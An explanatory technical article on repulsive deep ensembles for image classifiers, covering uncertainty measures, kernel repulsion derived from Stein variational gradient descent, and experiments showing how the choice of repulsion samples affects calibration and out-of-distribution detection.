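# Repulsive ensembles trained on artificial out-of-distribution samples: how sample quality limits calibration and detection

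## What is a repulsive ensemble, and why would it need artificial out-of-distribution samples?

A repulsive ensemble is a group of neural networks trained together on the same task, with an extra term in their training that pushes their predictions apart. Its designers want the predictions to differ only on inputs unlike anything in the training data, so that disagreement is a sign that none of the networks' answers deserves much trust.

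A single network does not reliably give such a warning. Most of this literature studies classifiers, networks that take an input such as a photograph and return a probability for each class on a fixed list, which has no entry for "something else". If a network that has learned ten kinds of animals and vehicles is given a picture of a house number, it will still divide 100% of its probability among those ten, often with most of it on one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The most probable class received 95% on average for CIFAR-10 test photographs, 80% for house numbers and 82.5% for smoothed random noise.

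They also proved a theorem that explains this overconfidence. Most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear inside each. An input that moves far enough in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region. From there, the class scores and the gaps between them grow with distance, so the top class's probability tends to 100%. The theorem doesn't strictly cover images, because pixel values have a limited range, but the measurements show the same overconfidence there. Those networks were from 2018, but Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, still describe networks as "routinely confidently wrong" on inputs outside the training distribution.

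The field calls an input from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and an input from any other source out-of-distribution, or OOD.

### Several networks instead of one

The standard starting point is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a way to estimate uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several networks (five by default), called members, whose predicted probabilities are averaged. The members train separately on the same data, but each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. In the paper's tests, giving each member its own random resample of the data made results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

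All members of the ensemble have to fit the same labels, so they should agree where there is training data. Elsewhere, training doesn't force them to agree, so ideally their answers differ, and to some extent they do. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, the averaged prediction became less certain as they added members. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

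But nothing in this method guarantees that the members will disagree far from the training data, and some agreement arises by chance. If five members each picked one of two classes by tossing a coin, all five would agree on one input in sixteen. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, use the term "uncertainty collapse" for cases where a handful of networks happen to agree far from the training data, so the ensemble looks confident where it has no evidence. They studied regression, where the network predicts a number, and five members are few enough for this to happen there too.

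Ensemble members share an architecture, a dataset and an objective. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) point out that their diversity depends on random initialization, the noise from training on small batches, and the number of different solutions training can reach. They argue that larger networks depend less on where they start, which makes diversity harder to maintain as models grow. In a toy regression task with two clusters of training points and a gap between them, their standard deep ensemble failed to show proper uncertainty in the gap.

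Lack of diversity is a bigger problem in ensembles that use less compute. Training five full networks takes five times as much compute as training one, so many researchers instead attach several output layers, or heads, to a single shared network, forming a last-layer ensemble. Because the heads receive the same features and labels, they learn nearly the same function. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), who classify satellite images this way, call this "diversity collapse" in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*. The same happens in BatchEnsemble, another parameter-sharing design. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that in a small test on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members hardly ever disagreed on familiar, shifted or OOD inputs, while the members of a deep ensemble disagreed substantially.

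### Two kinds of uncertainty

An averaged prediction can be uncertain even when the input is familiar. If a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7, a good classifier should give each a probability of about half, however much training data it has. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. The distinction depends partly on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that ignores how the die is thrown but predictable for one with enough microscopic detail. They class uncertainty about inputs from a new source as epistemic, although more data from the old source doesn't remove it.

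Ensembles offer a way to estimate the two separately. The entropy of a prediction p over classes c is

H[p] = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

It is zero when one class holds all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. For K members with predictions p₁ to p_K and average p̄, the two quantities that matter most are

predictive entropy = H[p̄]

mutual information = H[p̄] − (1/K) Σₖ H[pₖ].

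Predictive entropy combines both kinds of uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and subtracting it from the predictive entropy leaves the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree. Mutual information is zero exactly when all members give the same prediction.

Suppose two members face a two-class problem and give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Each member alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. Now suppose both members give (0.5, 0.5). The predictive entropy is again 0.693, but the members' average entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, although the first is desirable on a novel input and the second is what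 the ambiguous digit should produce. It is worse if both members give (0.99, 0.01) on a picture of a house number, because predictive entropy is then only 0.056 and mutual information is zero, so neither measure flags the input. Repulsion is meant to make the members disagree on such inputs, as they do in the first case.

In an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members aren't trained to disagree, disagreement adds less information than one might expect. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) split the uncertainty of 13 ensembles into disagreement and average member uncertainty, much as above but with variance in place of entropy. Disagreement rose on shifted images, but it was almost the same for familiar and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally unsure. It therefore mostly duplicated a signal that the individual members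 already carried. The shifted images still belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the finding doesn't settle what happens with new classes. It does weaken the case for treating disagreement as an independent warning sign, and it gives a reason to train the members to disagree.

### Measuring detection

To test detection, researchers take inputs from the training source and from another source, rank them all by an uncertainty score, and compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, OOD inputs tend to get lower uncertainty scores than in-distribution ones. Gillis and Spadon saw one detector fall to 22% on house numbers when it ran on the features of a small CIFAR-10 network.

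Which score worked better depended on the datasets. D'Angelo and Fortuin's ordinary deep ensemble, trained on pictures of clothing and tested against handwritten digits, reached 95.8% with predictive entropy and 97.5% with a measure of disagreement. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, it reached 84.3% with entropy and 73.6% with disagreement.

Results also depend on which inputs count as OOD. Inputs that look much like the training data are called near OOD, and the rest are called far OOD. Gillis and Spadon train on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as near OOD data and images of house numbers as far OOD data. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, train on all ten classes and use other collections of everyday photographs as near OOD data. These labels are conventions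 that don't rest on an agreed measure of distance, so two papers' near OOD tests may not be equally hard.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration concerns whether stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

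ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct and conf is their mean confidence. Take 100 predictions in three bins:

| Predictions in bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

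The ECE is 0.09. The last bin is underconfident and the others are overconfident, but their errors don't cancel out because ECE uses absolute values.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives every class 10% probability has an ECE of zero but is no better than guessing. Researchers therefore also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p(y | x) over test inputs x with true labels y. The loss on a single input is 0.105 if the model gives the correct class 90% probability and 4.6 if it gives it 1%, so confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best score on average only by giving the true probabilities.

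Haußmann and colleagues note that most uncertainty methods are calibrated only for data from the same distribution as the training set. The common test of calibration under distribution shift is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The classes stay the same, so each image still has a correct label against which to check the model's confidence. A picture of a house number belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so tests on novel classes use AUROC instead.

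One measure can change without the other. ECE on ordinary test photographs involves no novel inputs. AUROC depends only on how the uncertainty scores are ranked, so halving every score would not change it.

### The datasets

Most experiments on repulsive ensembles draw on a small stock of public image collections.

| Dataset | Content | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes | Training data; each can serve as near OOD data for the other |
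| TinyImageNet | Small photographs in 200 classes | Near OOD data for CIFAR |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers | Far OOD data for CIFAR |
| Textures, Places365 | Surface patterns; scenes | Far OOD data for CIFAR |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Training data |
| Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST, NotMNIST, Omniglot | Clothing; Japanese characters; letters in many fonts; characters from many alphabets | OOD data for MNIST |
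| EMNIST | Handwritten letters and digits | OOD data for MNIST, or a stand-in during training |
| Dirty-MNIST | MNIST plus artificial digits that fit several classes | Training data for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty |

These images are small by current standards. Training on them takes little compute, which matters when each experiment needs several networks and several repetitions, but good results on them don't guarantee good results on larger problems.

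### Where should the push act?

Repulsion has to compare the members' predictions, because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function, for example when they differ only in the order of their hidden units. Gillis and Spadon saw a similar problem when they forced the weights of the heads in a last-layer ensemble almost completely apart. On familiar inputs, the ensemble's predictions still varied about 440 times less across members than those of a deep ensemble. Predictions can only be compared on particular inputs, so someone has to choose these inputs, which are called repulsion samples.

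The
 training data are the easiest inputs on which to encourage diversity, and D'Angelo and Fortuin used batches of them. Jain and colleagues object that members that differ on the training data may still agree far from it, where their disagreement is needed to flag unfamiliar inputs. They sample from the whole input space instead. This is hard to do well for photographs because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and choosing them at random produces an image that looks like static.

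The ideal repulsion samples would be the novel inputs that the system will meet in use, but nobody has those in advance. For a satellite classifier, Anumasa and colleagues note that the sensor, region, season, atmosphere or type of land cover could change. Researchers therefore use artificial OOD samples, such as noise, blurred or shuffled training images, and pictures from other datasets. Steger and colleagues warn that repulsion brings no improvement if the samples don't cover the inputs that matter in deployment. The method's usefulness then depends on whether disagreement learned on the artificial samples carries over to inputs that were unavailable during training, and on how good the samples must be for that to happen.

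## How does a repulsion term push members apart?

In an ordinary ensemble, each training step moves a member towards weights that fit the training data better. Repulsion adds a second movement, away from the other members. D'Angelo and Fortuin write the step for member i, with weights wᵢ, as

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε · [ ∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

Here ε is the step size, D is the training data, ∇ is the gradient with respect to wᵢ, and the sums run over all n members, including member i.

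The attraction term is ∇ log p(wᵢ | D). The Bayesian posterior p(w | D) measures how plausible the weights w are, given the data and a prior assumption about which weights are likely. Following this gradient amounts to ordinary training. In the log posterior, the data term is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed, and the usual Gaussian prior acts as weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. With the attraction term alone, each member trains independently, which gives a deep ensemble.

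The fraction is the repulsion term. It depends on a kernel k, a similarity score that is 1 for identical members and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The usual choice is a Gaussian, k = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two members and σ is the kernel's width. Moving member i closer to another member raises their similarity, so the gradient of k points towards that other member, and the minus sign reverses it, which pushes member i away. The fraction equals the gradient of log Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ), so adding that logarithm to member i's loss while holding the other members fixed gives the same push.

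### Two members and one kernel

Take two members at distance d and a kernel of width 1, so that k = exp(−d²/2). Each member's similarity to itself is 1 and has no gradient, which makes the denominator 1 + k. The gradient of k has length d·k, so each member gets a push of

d·k / (1 + k)

The push is about 0.05 at distance 0.1, 0.38 at distance 1 and 0.03 at distance 3, with a peak of 0.39 near distance 1.2. The weak push at distance 0.1 is a problem because nearly identical members most need separating. At distance 3 it is harmless, since those members already differ. There is no push at exactly zero distance, so two members that start with the same weights and see the same batches would stay identical throughout training. Repulsion can only widen an existing difference, so the members still need different random starts.

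Changing the width moves the peak:

| Distance | Push, width 0.1 | Push, width 1 | Push, width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.78 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 3 | about 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

A narrow kernel pushes members apart strongly, but only when they have almost merged. A wide kernel acts over longer distances but more weakly, and the attraction can overcome it entirely. Suppose the posterior over a single weight is a bell curve with standard deviation s, and two members sit symmetrically about its centre, a distance d apart. The attraction pulls each one inwards with strength d/(2s²), while the repulsion never exceeds d/(2σ²), where σ is the kernel's width. If the kernel is wider than the posterior, the attraction is stronger at every distance and both members end up at the centre. With s = 2 and σ = 1, they settle about 0.99 either side of the centre, which is still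 only about half the posterior's standard deviation.

Nobody knows the right width in advance, and it changes as the members move, so most implementations reset it during training from the median distance between members. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, set σ² to the median squared distance divided by 2 log M, for M members. A pair at the median distance then always has a similarity of 1/M. In the two-member case, k stays at 0.5 and the push becomes 0.46/d, so it now grows as the members approach each other, from 0.15 at distance 3 to 4.6 at distance 0.1. D'Angelo and Fortuin also found that an adaptive width worked better than a single tuned value. However, if two members out of twenty nearly coincide and the rest are far apart, the median reflects the rest, and the close pair again gets little push.

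### Where the rule comes from

The idea of training with a kernel between members comes from Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang proposed in 2016 as a way to approximate a posterior with a set of points, or particles. Its update direction for member i is

(1/n) Σⱼ [ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇ log p(wⱼ | D) + ∇k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ]

where both gradients are with respect to wⱼ. The second part is a repulsion much like the one above. The first part is less familiar: a member follows a weighted average of all the members' training gradients, in which similar members count for more. D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel (2021), in *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles*, show that a deep ensemble is the special case in which the kernel is zero for any two different members. The averaging and the repulsion then both disappear.

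Sharing gradients helps if similar members need similar corrections. D'Angelo and Fortuin doubt that this holds for neural networks, where distances between high-dimensional weight vectors mean little and the posterior has many separate peaks. In their update rule, each member keeps its full training gradient, and only the repulsion term depends on the other members.

They derived the rule by imagining so many members that they form a cloud with density ρ(w). The aim is to make ρ match the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch: it is the average of log ρ(w) − log p(w | D) over the cloud (up to a constant), and it is smallest when the two distributions are equal. To reduce it as fast as possible, one also needs a notion of distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another.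 Steepest descent under this distance, called a Wasserstein gradient flow, moves each member with velocity

∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log ρ(w)

Members move towards plausible weights and away from crowded regions, and they stop moving when ρ equals the posterior. There is no formula for ρ, so D'Angelo and Fortuin use kernel density estimation, which centres a kernel on each member and averages the kernels. The fraction in the update rule is the gradient of the logarithm of this estimate, which is why it has that denominator. Two more elaborate estimators of the same gradient gave nearly the same results in their image experiments.

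Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, multiplies the repulsion by an adjustable factor γ. By the same derivation, the two forces then balance when ρ is proportional to p(w | D) raised to the power 1/γ. A factor above 1 flattens the target, and the members spread further than the posterior justifies. This is easy to do by accident, because the log posterior sums the loss over all N training examples, whereas most training code averages it. Code that averages the loss and leaves the repulsion unchanged in effect sets γ to N.

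The ensemble converges to the Bayesian posterior only if the number of members goes to infinity, the estimate of ∇ log ρ becomes exact in that limit, and the steps are small enough to follow the continuous flow. With kernel density estimation, the second condition requires the kernel to be a symmetric probability density whose width shrinks suitably as members are added. D'Angelo and Fortuin leave explicit error bounds to future work, so the theorem does not bound the error for an ensemble of five or twenty. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used 20 members to estimate a density over hundreds of thousands of weights.

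Adding suitable random noise to SVGD removes the need for infinitely many members, as D'Angelo and colleagues explain, but it requires unlimited training time instead. Over that time, the members visit each region of the posterior in proportion to its probability, but a deployed ensemble contains only their positions at one moment. Even if the ensemble converged perfectly to the posterior, its uncertainty on inputs far from the training data would depend largely on the prior.

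It is therefore safer to regard the Bayesian argument as the reason for the rule's form, and to judge the resulting ensembles by experiment.

### What should the kernel compare?

So far the distance d has been between weights, which is the simplest choice but a poor one for neural networks, because different weights can produce the same function. A layer of 50 hidden units, as in D'Angelo and Fortuin's toy networks, can be reordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways without changing the function. ReLU units also have a scaling symmetry, so a unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1 computes the same thing as one with incoming weight 4 and outgoing weight 0.25. These two pairs of weights are 3.09 apart, so a kernel of width 1 gives them a similarity close to zero and a push of only 0.03. The ensemble then contains the same function twice, with almost no repulsion between the two copies.

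Function-space repulsion instead compares the members' outputs. At each step, the program draws a batch of repulsion samples as well as a batch of training data. It runs every member on the repulsion samples and joins each member's outputs into one list, which has 1,280 numbers for 128 images and ten classes. The kernel compares these lists. Its gradient gives the change needed in each output, and backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients, converts this into a change of weights. Two members that compute the same function have distance zero, even if their weights differ. However, the kernel compares members only on the chosen inputs, so any guarantee is limited to those inputs.

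The program can compare either the members' class probabilities or their logits, the raw scores from which a classifier computes those probabilities. Logits bring back a small redundancy, because adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. D'Angelo and colleagues tried both with a hybrid form of SVGD, which averages members' gradients according to how similar their weights are and repels members according to how similar their outputs are. Logits gave better detection when the training data were pictures of clothing, and probabilities did slightly better on CIFAR-10.

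They also found that results depend on how desired output changes are converted into weight changes. To update one member, an earlier function-space version of SVGD averages the desired output changes of all members, then converts the average into weight changes as if every member responded to its weights the way that member does. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, this version reached an AUROC of 78.2% using entropy and an accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 85.4% on both for a deep ensemble. The hybrid reached an AUROC of 86.1%. Adding noise raised the hybrid's AUROC to 89.0% but also raised its calibration error from 0.069 to 0.220.

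Repulsion can also act inside the network. Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, compare members by their internal features, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next. Comparing these number by number would run into the reordering problem again. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids it by asking which inputs each network treats as similar. For N inputs, the program computes an N × N table K of similarities between their features in one network, and a second table for the other network. It then compares the tables:

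CKA(K¹, K²) = HSIC(K¹, K²) / √( HSIC(K¹, K¹) · HSIC(K², K²) )

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is tr(K¹HK²H)/(N − 1)², where the matrix H subtracts averages from the tables K¹ and K². Reordering a layer's units doesn't change either table, and the denominator removes differences in overall scale.

Geometrically, each centred table becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1, and CKA is cos φ, where φ is the angle between two points. Minimising CKA directly has the same weakness as the fixed Gaussian kernel. The slope of cos φ is −sin φ, which is nearly zero for two nearly identical networks. Smerkous and colleagues therefore minimise hyperspherical energy, which is φ to the power −s, by analogy with charged particles that repel each other on a sphere. For s = 2, the size of its slope is 2/φ³:

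| Angle φ (radians) | Slope of CKA | Slope of hyperspherical energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| 1.57 (a right angle) | 1.00 | 0.52 |

In a test with random points on an ordinary sphere, minimising cosine similarity left the points in two clusters on opposite sides. Minimising the energy spread them evenly and reached a lower total cosine similarity than minimising cosine similarity directly.

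The benefit on images varied. Smerkous and colleagues trained five small networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested them against pictures of clothing. Feature repulsion on the training data alone raised the AUROC for detecting the clothing by entropy from 86.1% to 94.7%, but it raised the calibration error from 1.3% to 3.2%. They also trained five larger networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against pictures of house numbers. The plain ensemble already reached 96.2% there, and the same repulsion added half a point and lowered the calibration error from 1.1% to 0.6%.

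Trinh and colleagues' method, FoRDE (first-order repulsive deep ensemble), repels members by their input gradients, which describe how a prediction would respond to small changes in each pixel. Functions with different gradients must be different, and functions with the same gradient everywhere can differ only by a constant. Members can have different gradients and still agree on a training example, just as two lines can cross with slopes of +1 and −1 and be 1 apart half a unit further on. FoRDE takes the gradient of the correct class's log-probability at each training image, rescales it to length 1 and applies a Gaussian kernel. Without the rescaling, the gradients would shrink towards zero as the members became confident. Computing the gradients slows training. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 101 seconds, compared with 31 for a deep ensemble.

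Trinh and colleagues compared all four kinds of repulsion using ten-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-100. The last column gives accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of the test images. The feature method in this table, which Yashima and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't use CKA.

| Repulsion between | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deep ensemble) | 81.8% | 0.70 | 0.041 | 54.3% |
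| Weights | 81.7% | 0.70 | 0.043 | 54.2% |
| Outputs | 80.1% | 0.76 | 0.042 | 51.9% |
| Features | 82.1% | 0.75 | 0.072 | 54.8% |
| Input gradients, all directions equal | 82.1% | 0.70 | 0.043 | 54.1% |
| Input gradients, main directions favoured | 81.4% | 0.71 | 0.039 | 56.1% |

Repelling weights changed almost nothing, and repelling outputs made the ensemble worse. The outputs were computed on training images, a choice with its own problems. The only clear improvement on corrupted images came from a version of FoRDE that pushes harder along the directions in which the training images vary most. Plain gradient repulsion showed no such gain, so the improvement seems to come more from the choice of directions than from repulsion itself. All of these measures concern classes the networks had learned, so they don't show which space is best for detecting new ones.

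### D'Angelo and Fortuin's experiments

The clearest evidence that function-space repulsion can work as intended comes from toy problems. One is the regression task where D'Angelo and Fortuin's plain ensemble was too confident in the gap between two clusters of training points. They fitted 50 small networks with each method and used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that is the standard for approximating posteriors of small networks, as a reference. Both methods with weight-space repulsion were also too confident in the gap. With function-space repulsion, the members spread out there, and their uncertainty closely followed the reference.

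Their toy classification task used 100 ensemble members and 200 data points in five clusters on a ring. Again, the weight-space methods were uncertain only near the class boundaries and the centre of the ring, and were confident far outside it. The function-space version of their own rule was confident near the data and uncertain elsewhere. The function-space version of SVGD also repelled outputs but remained overconfident far from the data.

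In the image experiments, they trained 50 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST digits as the OOD data, and 20 larger networks on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD data. They scored inputs by predictive entropy and by model disagreement, which is based on the squared gap between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's average. Smerkous and colleagues reprint some of the CIFAR-10 disagreement figures as mutual information, which is a different measure. The table gives AUROC in per cent for the versions with kernel density estimation.

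| Method | Clothing vs digits, entropy | Clothing vs digits, disagreement | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers, entropy | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.8 | 97.5 | 84.3 | 73.6 |
| Weight-space repulsion (kde-WGD) | 96.0 | 97.0 | 83.8 | 73.5 |
| Function-space repulsion (kde-fWGD) | 97.1 | 98.0 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Hyper-deep ensemble | 96.8 | 98.1 | 78.9 | 74.3 |

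On the clothing data, function-space repulsion improved both scores a little. The hyper-deep ensemble, which has no repulsion and instead gives its members different strengths of weight decay, did about as well. Differences between members therefore seem to have helped on this data, whether or not repulsion produced them.

On CIFAR-10, function-space repulsion improved detection by disagreement by 2.2 points but worsened detection by entropy by 5.2. Entropy was the better score for every method, so the best detector in the comparison was the plain ensemble. Function-space repulsion also lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.9%, while the calibration error improved slightly, from 0.049 to 0.044. The ratio of the members' disagreement on house numbers to their disagreement on test photographs rose from 1.67 to 1.75, but the corresponding ratio for entropy fell from 2.24 to 1.97. These 2021 results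 come from networks that were weak even for their time, with repulsion applied to training images, so they provide little evidence about what repulsion on better-chosen inputs could do.

### Ten heads on one frozen network

Deep ensembles already take a lot of computation, and repulsion adds more. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble can train one after another, but repelling members must train together because each member's update depends on the others' current outputs. In 2024, Steger and colleagues reduced the computation by making only the last layer an ensemble. They remove the final layer of a trained network and freeze the rest, called the base, then train ten new linear heads side by side on top of it. Each head multiplies the base's features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class. The repulsion acts between the heads' outputs.

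With d features, K classes and n heads, the number of trainable parameters is

(d × K + K) × n

The base in the CIFAR experiments was a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large image classifier with 640 features. Each CIFAR-10 head has 6,400 weights and 10 biases, so ten heads have 64,100 parameters. Ten heads for CIFAR-100 have 641,000. The base runs once per image, and the heads add a few small matrix multiplications. Klein found that this last-layer ensemble made predictions faster than deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off.

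Freezing the base loses the accuracy gain from using several full networks. On CIFAR-100, the heads reached about 80.6% accuracy, roughly the same as the original network, while five separate networks reached 83.3%.

Steger and colleagues' heads also offer a cleaner test of weight-space repulsion. On Dirty-MNIST, heads with repelled weights and heads without any repulsion scored the same to two decimal places on every measure, and on CIFAR-10 they differed by less than 0.2 points. Hidden-unit symmetries can't explain this, because a linear head has no hidden units. More likely, random starting weights already placed the heads so far apart that the kernel hardly pushed them, or the push changed weights on features that hardly vary. In either case, the distance between the heads' weights did not reliably indicate how much their predictions differed.

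The heads are linear, so the difference between two heads' scores on an input with features z is (W₁ − W₂)z plus a constant, where W₁ and W₂ are their weight matrices. For function-space repulsion to make the heads agree on familiar inputs and disagree on novel ones, their weights must differ mainly along directions in which familiar features have small components and novel features have larger ones. Repulsion samples can reveal these directions if the base preserves them. If the base gives a novel image the same features as a familiar one, every head gives both images the same scores, so repulsion cannot make the heads agree on one and disagree on the other.

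## What goes wrong when members are pushed apart on the training data itself?

Training images are convenient repulsion samples, but they leave the members the least room to disagree. If a photograph is labelled "cat", the classification loss pushes every member towards a high probability for "cat", while repulsion on the same photograph pushes their predictions apart.

A probability can't exceed 1, so when members already give the right class a probability near 1, repulsion can separate them only by lowering that probability in at least one member. Suppose two members both give the right class 99%, so their average has a loss of 0.010. If repulsion lowers one member to 70%, the average drops to 84.5% and the loss rises to 0.168. The mutual information also rises above zero, which wrongly indicates epistemic uncertainty about a familiar image. Repulsion on the training data also doesn't require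 the members' predictions to differ anywhere else.

Steger and colleagues tested this with their ten linear heads on a frozen network. They used CIFAR-10 both to train the heads and as the source of repulsion samples, then did the same with CIFAR-100. The AUROC figures use mutual information as the score.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, no repulsion | CIFAR-10, repulsion on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, no repulsion | CIFAR-100, repulsion on CIFAR-100 |
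|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.97% | 5.73% | 3.64% | 6.38% |
| NLL | 0.136 | 0.191 | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, TinyImageNet | 89.7% | 44.8% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| AUROC, Places365 | 91.1% | 44.7% | 78.8% | 57.7% |
| AUROC, Textures | 89.9% | 42.0% | 85.6% | 51.5% |

With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the AUROC on house numbers also fell, from 85.9% to 45.8%. Accuracy stayed at 80.6%, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The choice of samples caused it, rather than repulsion itself. When Steger and colleagues repelled the CIFAR-10 heads on CIFAR-100 photographs instead, the AUROC on TinyImageNet and Places365 was about 91%.

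The calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 was 5.73%, and a good deal of it probably comes from underconfidence. The original network classifies about 96% of the test images correctly. If the heads keep that accuracy, overconfidence can add at most about 4 points to the ECE, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

### How a detector falls below 50%

The AUROC fell below 50% because the heads tended to disagree more about images from the training source than about images from elsewhere. Suppose three images from the training source have a mutual information of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, and three from elsewhere have 0.02, 0.07 and 0.08. The image from elsewhere has the higher value in four of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 44%.

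A possible cause is that repulsion on training images pushes the members' weights apart on features that are strong in those images. Because the heads are linear, the members will then disagree less on a novel photograph that activates those features more weakly.

Reversing the detector's score would raise the result on Textures from 42% to only 58%, far below the 89.9% without repulsion. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points on Textures.

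The damage was much smaller on Dirty-MNIST. Repulsion on the training images raised the ECE from 1.00% to 1.18% and lowered the AUROC for telling OOD images from ambiguous digits from 96.2% to 95.4%. In another comparison with four base networks and four OOD datasets, repulsion never changed that AUROC by more than 0.11 points, so it seems to have hardly affected the heads' predictions.

### Older penalties on training data

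Researchers encouraged disagreement on training data long before they used kernels for it. In 1999, Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed negative correlation learning for networks that predict a number. If member m predicts μₘ and the average prediction is μ̄, the penalty is

Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄) · Σⱼ≠ₘ (μⱼ − μ̄)

The deviations from the average add up to zero, so the inner sum equals −(μₘ − μ̄), and the whole penalty equals −Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)². Lowering the penalty therefore spreads the predictions out. MOD-in, a variant that Jain and colleagues tested alongside their main method, rewards the variance of the members' predictions at training points, which is equivalent up to a scale factor.

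In regression, pushing members apart on the training data can help. Jain and colleagues trained four networks to predict men's ages from 2,000 photographs and held out the oldest 10% of people as the OOD set. On that set, the NLL fell from 1.310 for a deep ensemble to 1.263 with MOD-in and 1.173 with negative correlation. Sampling from the whole input space gave the best result, 1.129. The two training-data penalties differ only in scale, so the gap between them probably reflects tuning and chance. The gap between negative correlation and the best method is smaller, so it calls for caution too. Neither penalty hurt predictions for familiar ages, but the researchers had tuned the penalty strength on validation data. In their other regression tasks, pushing too strongly fairly consistently worsened predictions on familiar data.

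Pushing members apart on the training data causes more problems in classification. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, trained ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10. Negative correlation regularisation destabilised training at any weight above 0.00001. At that weight it had almost no effect, with accuracy going from 93.6% to 93.4% and the ECE staying at 0.023.

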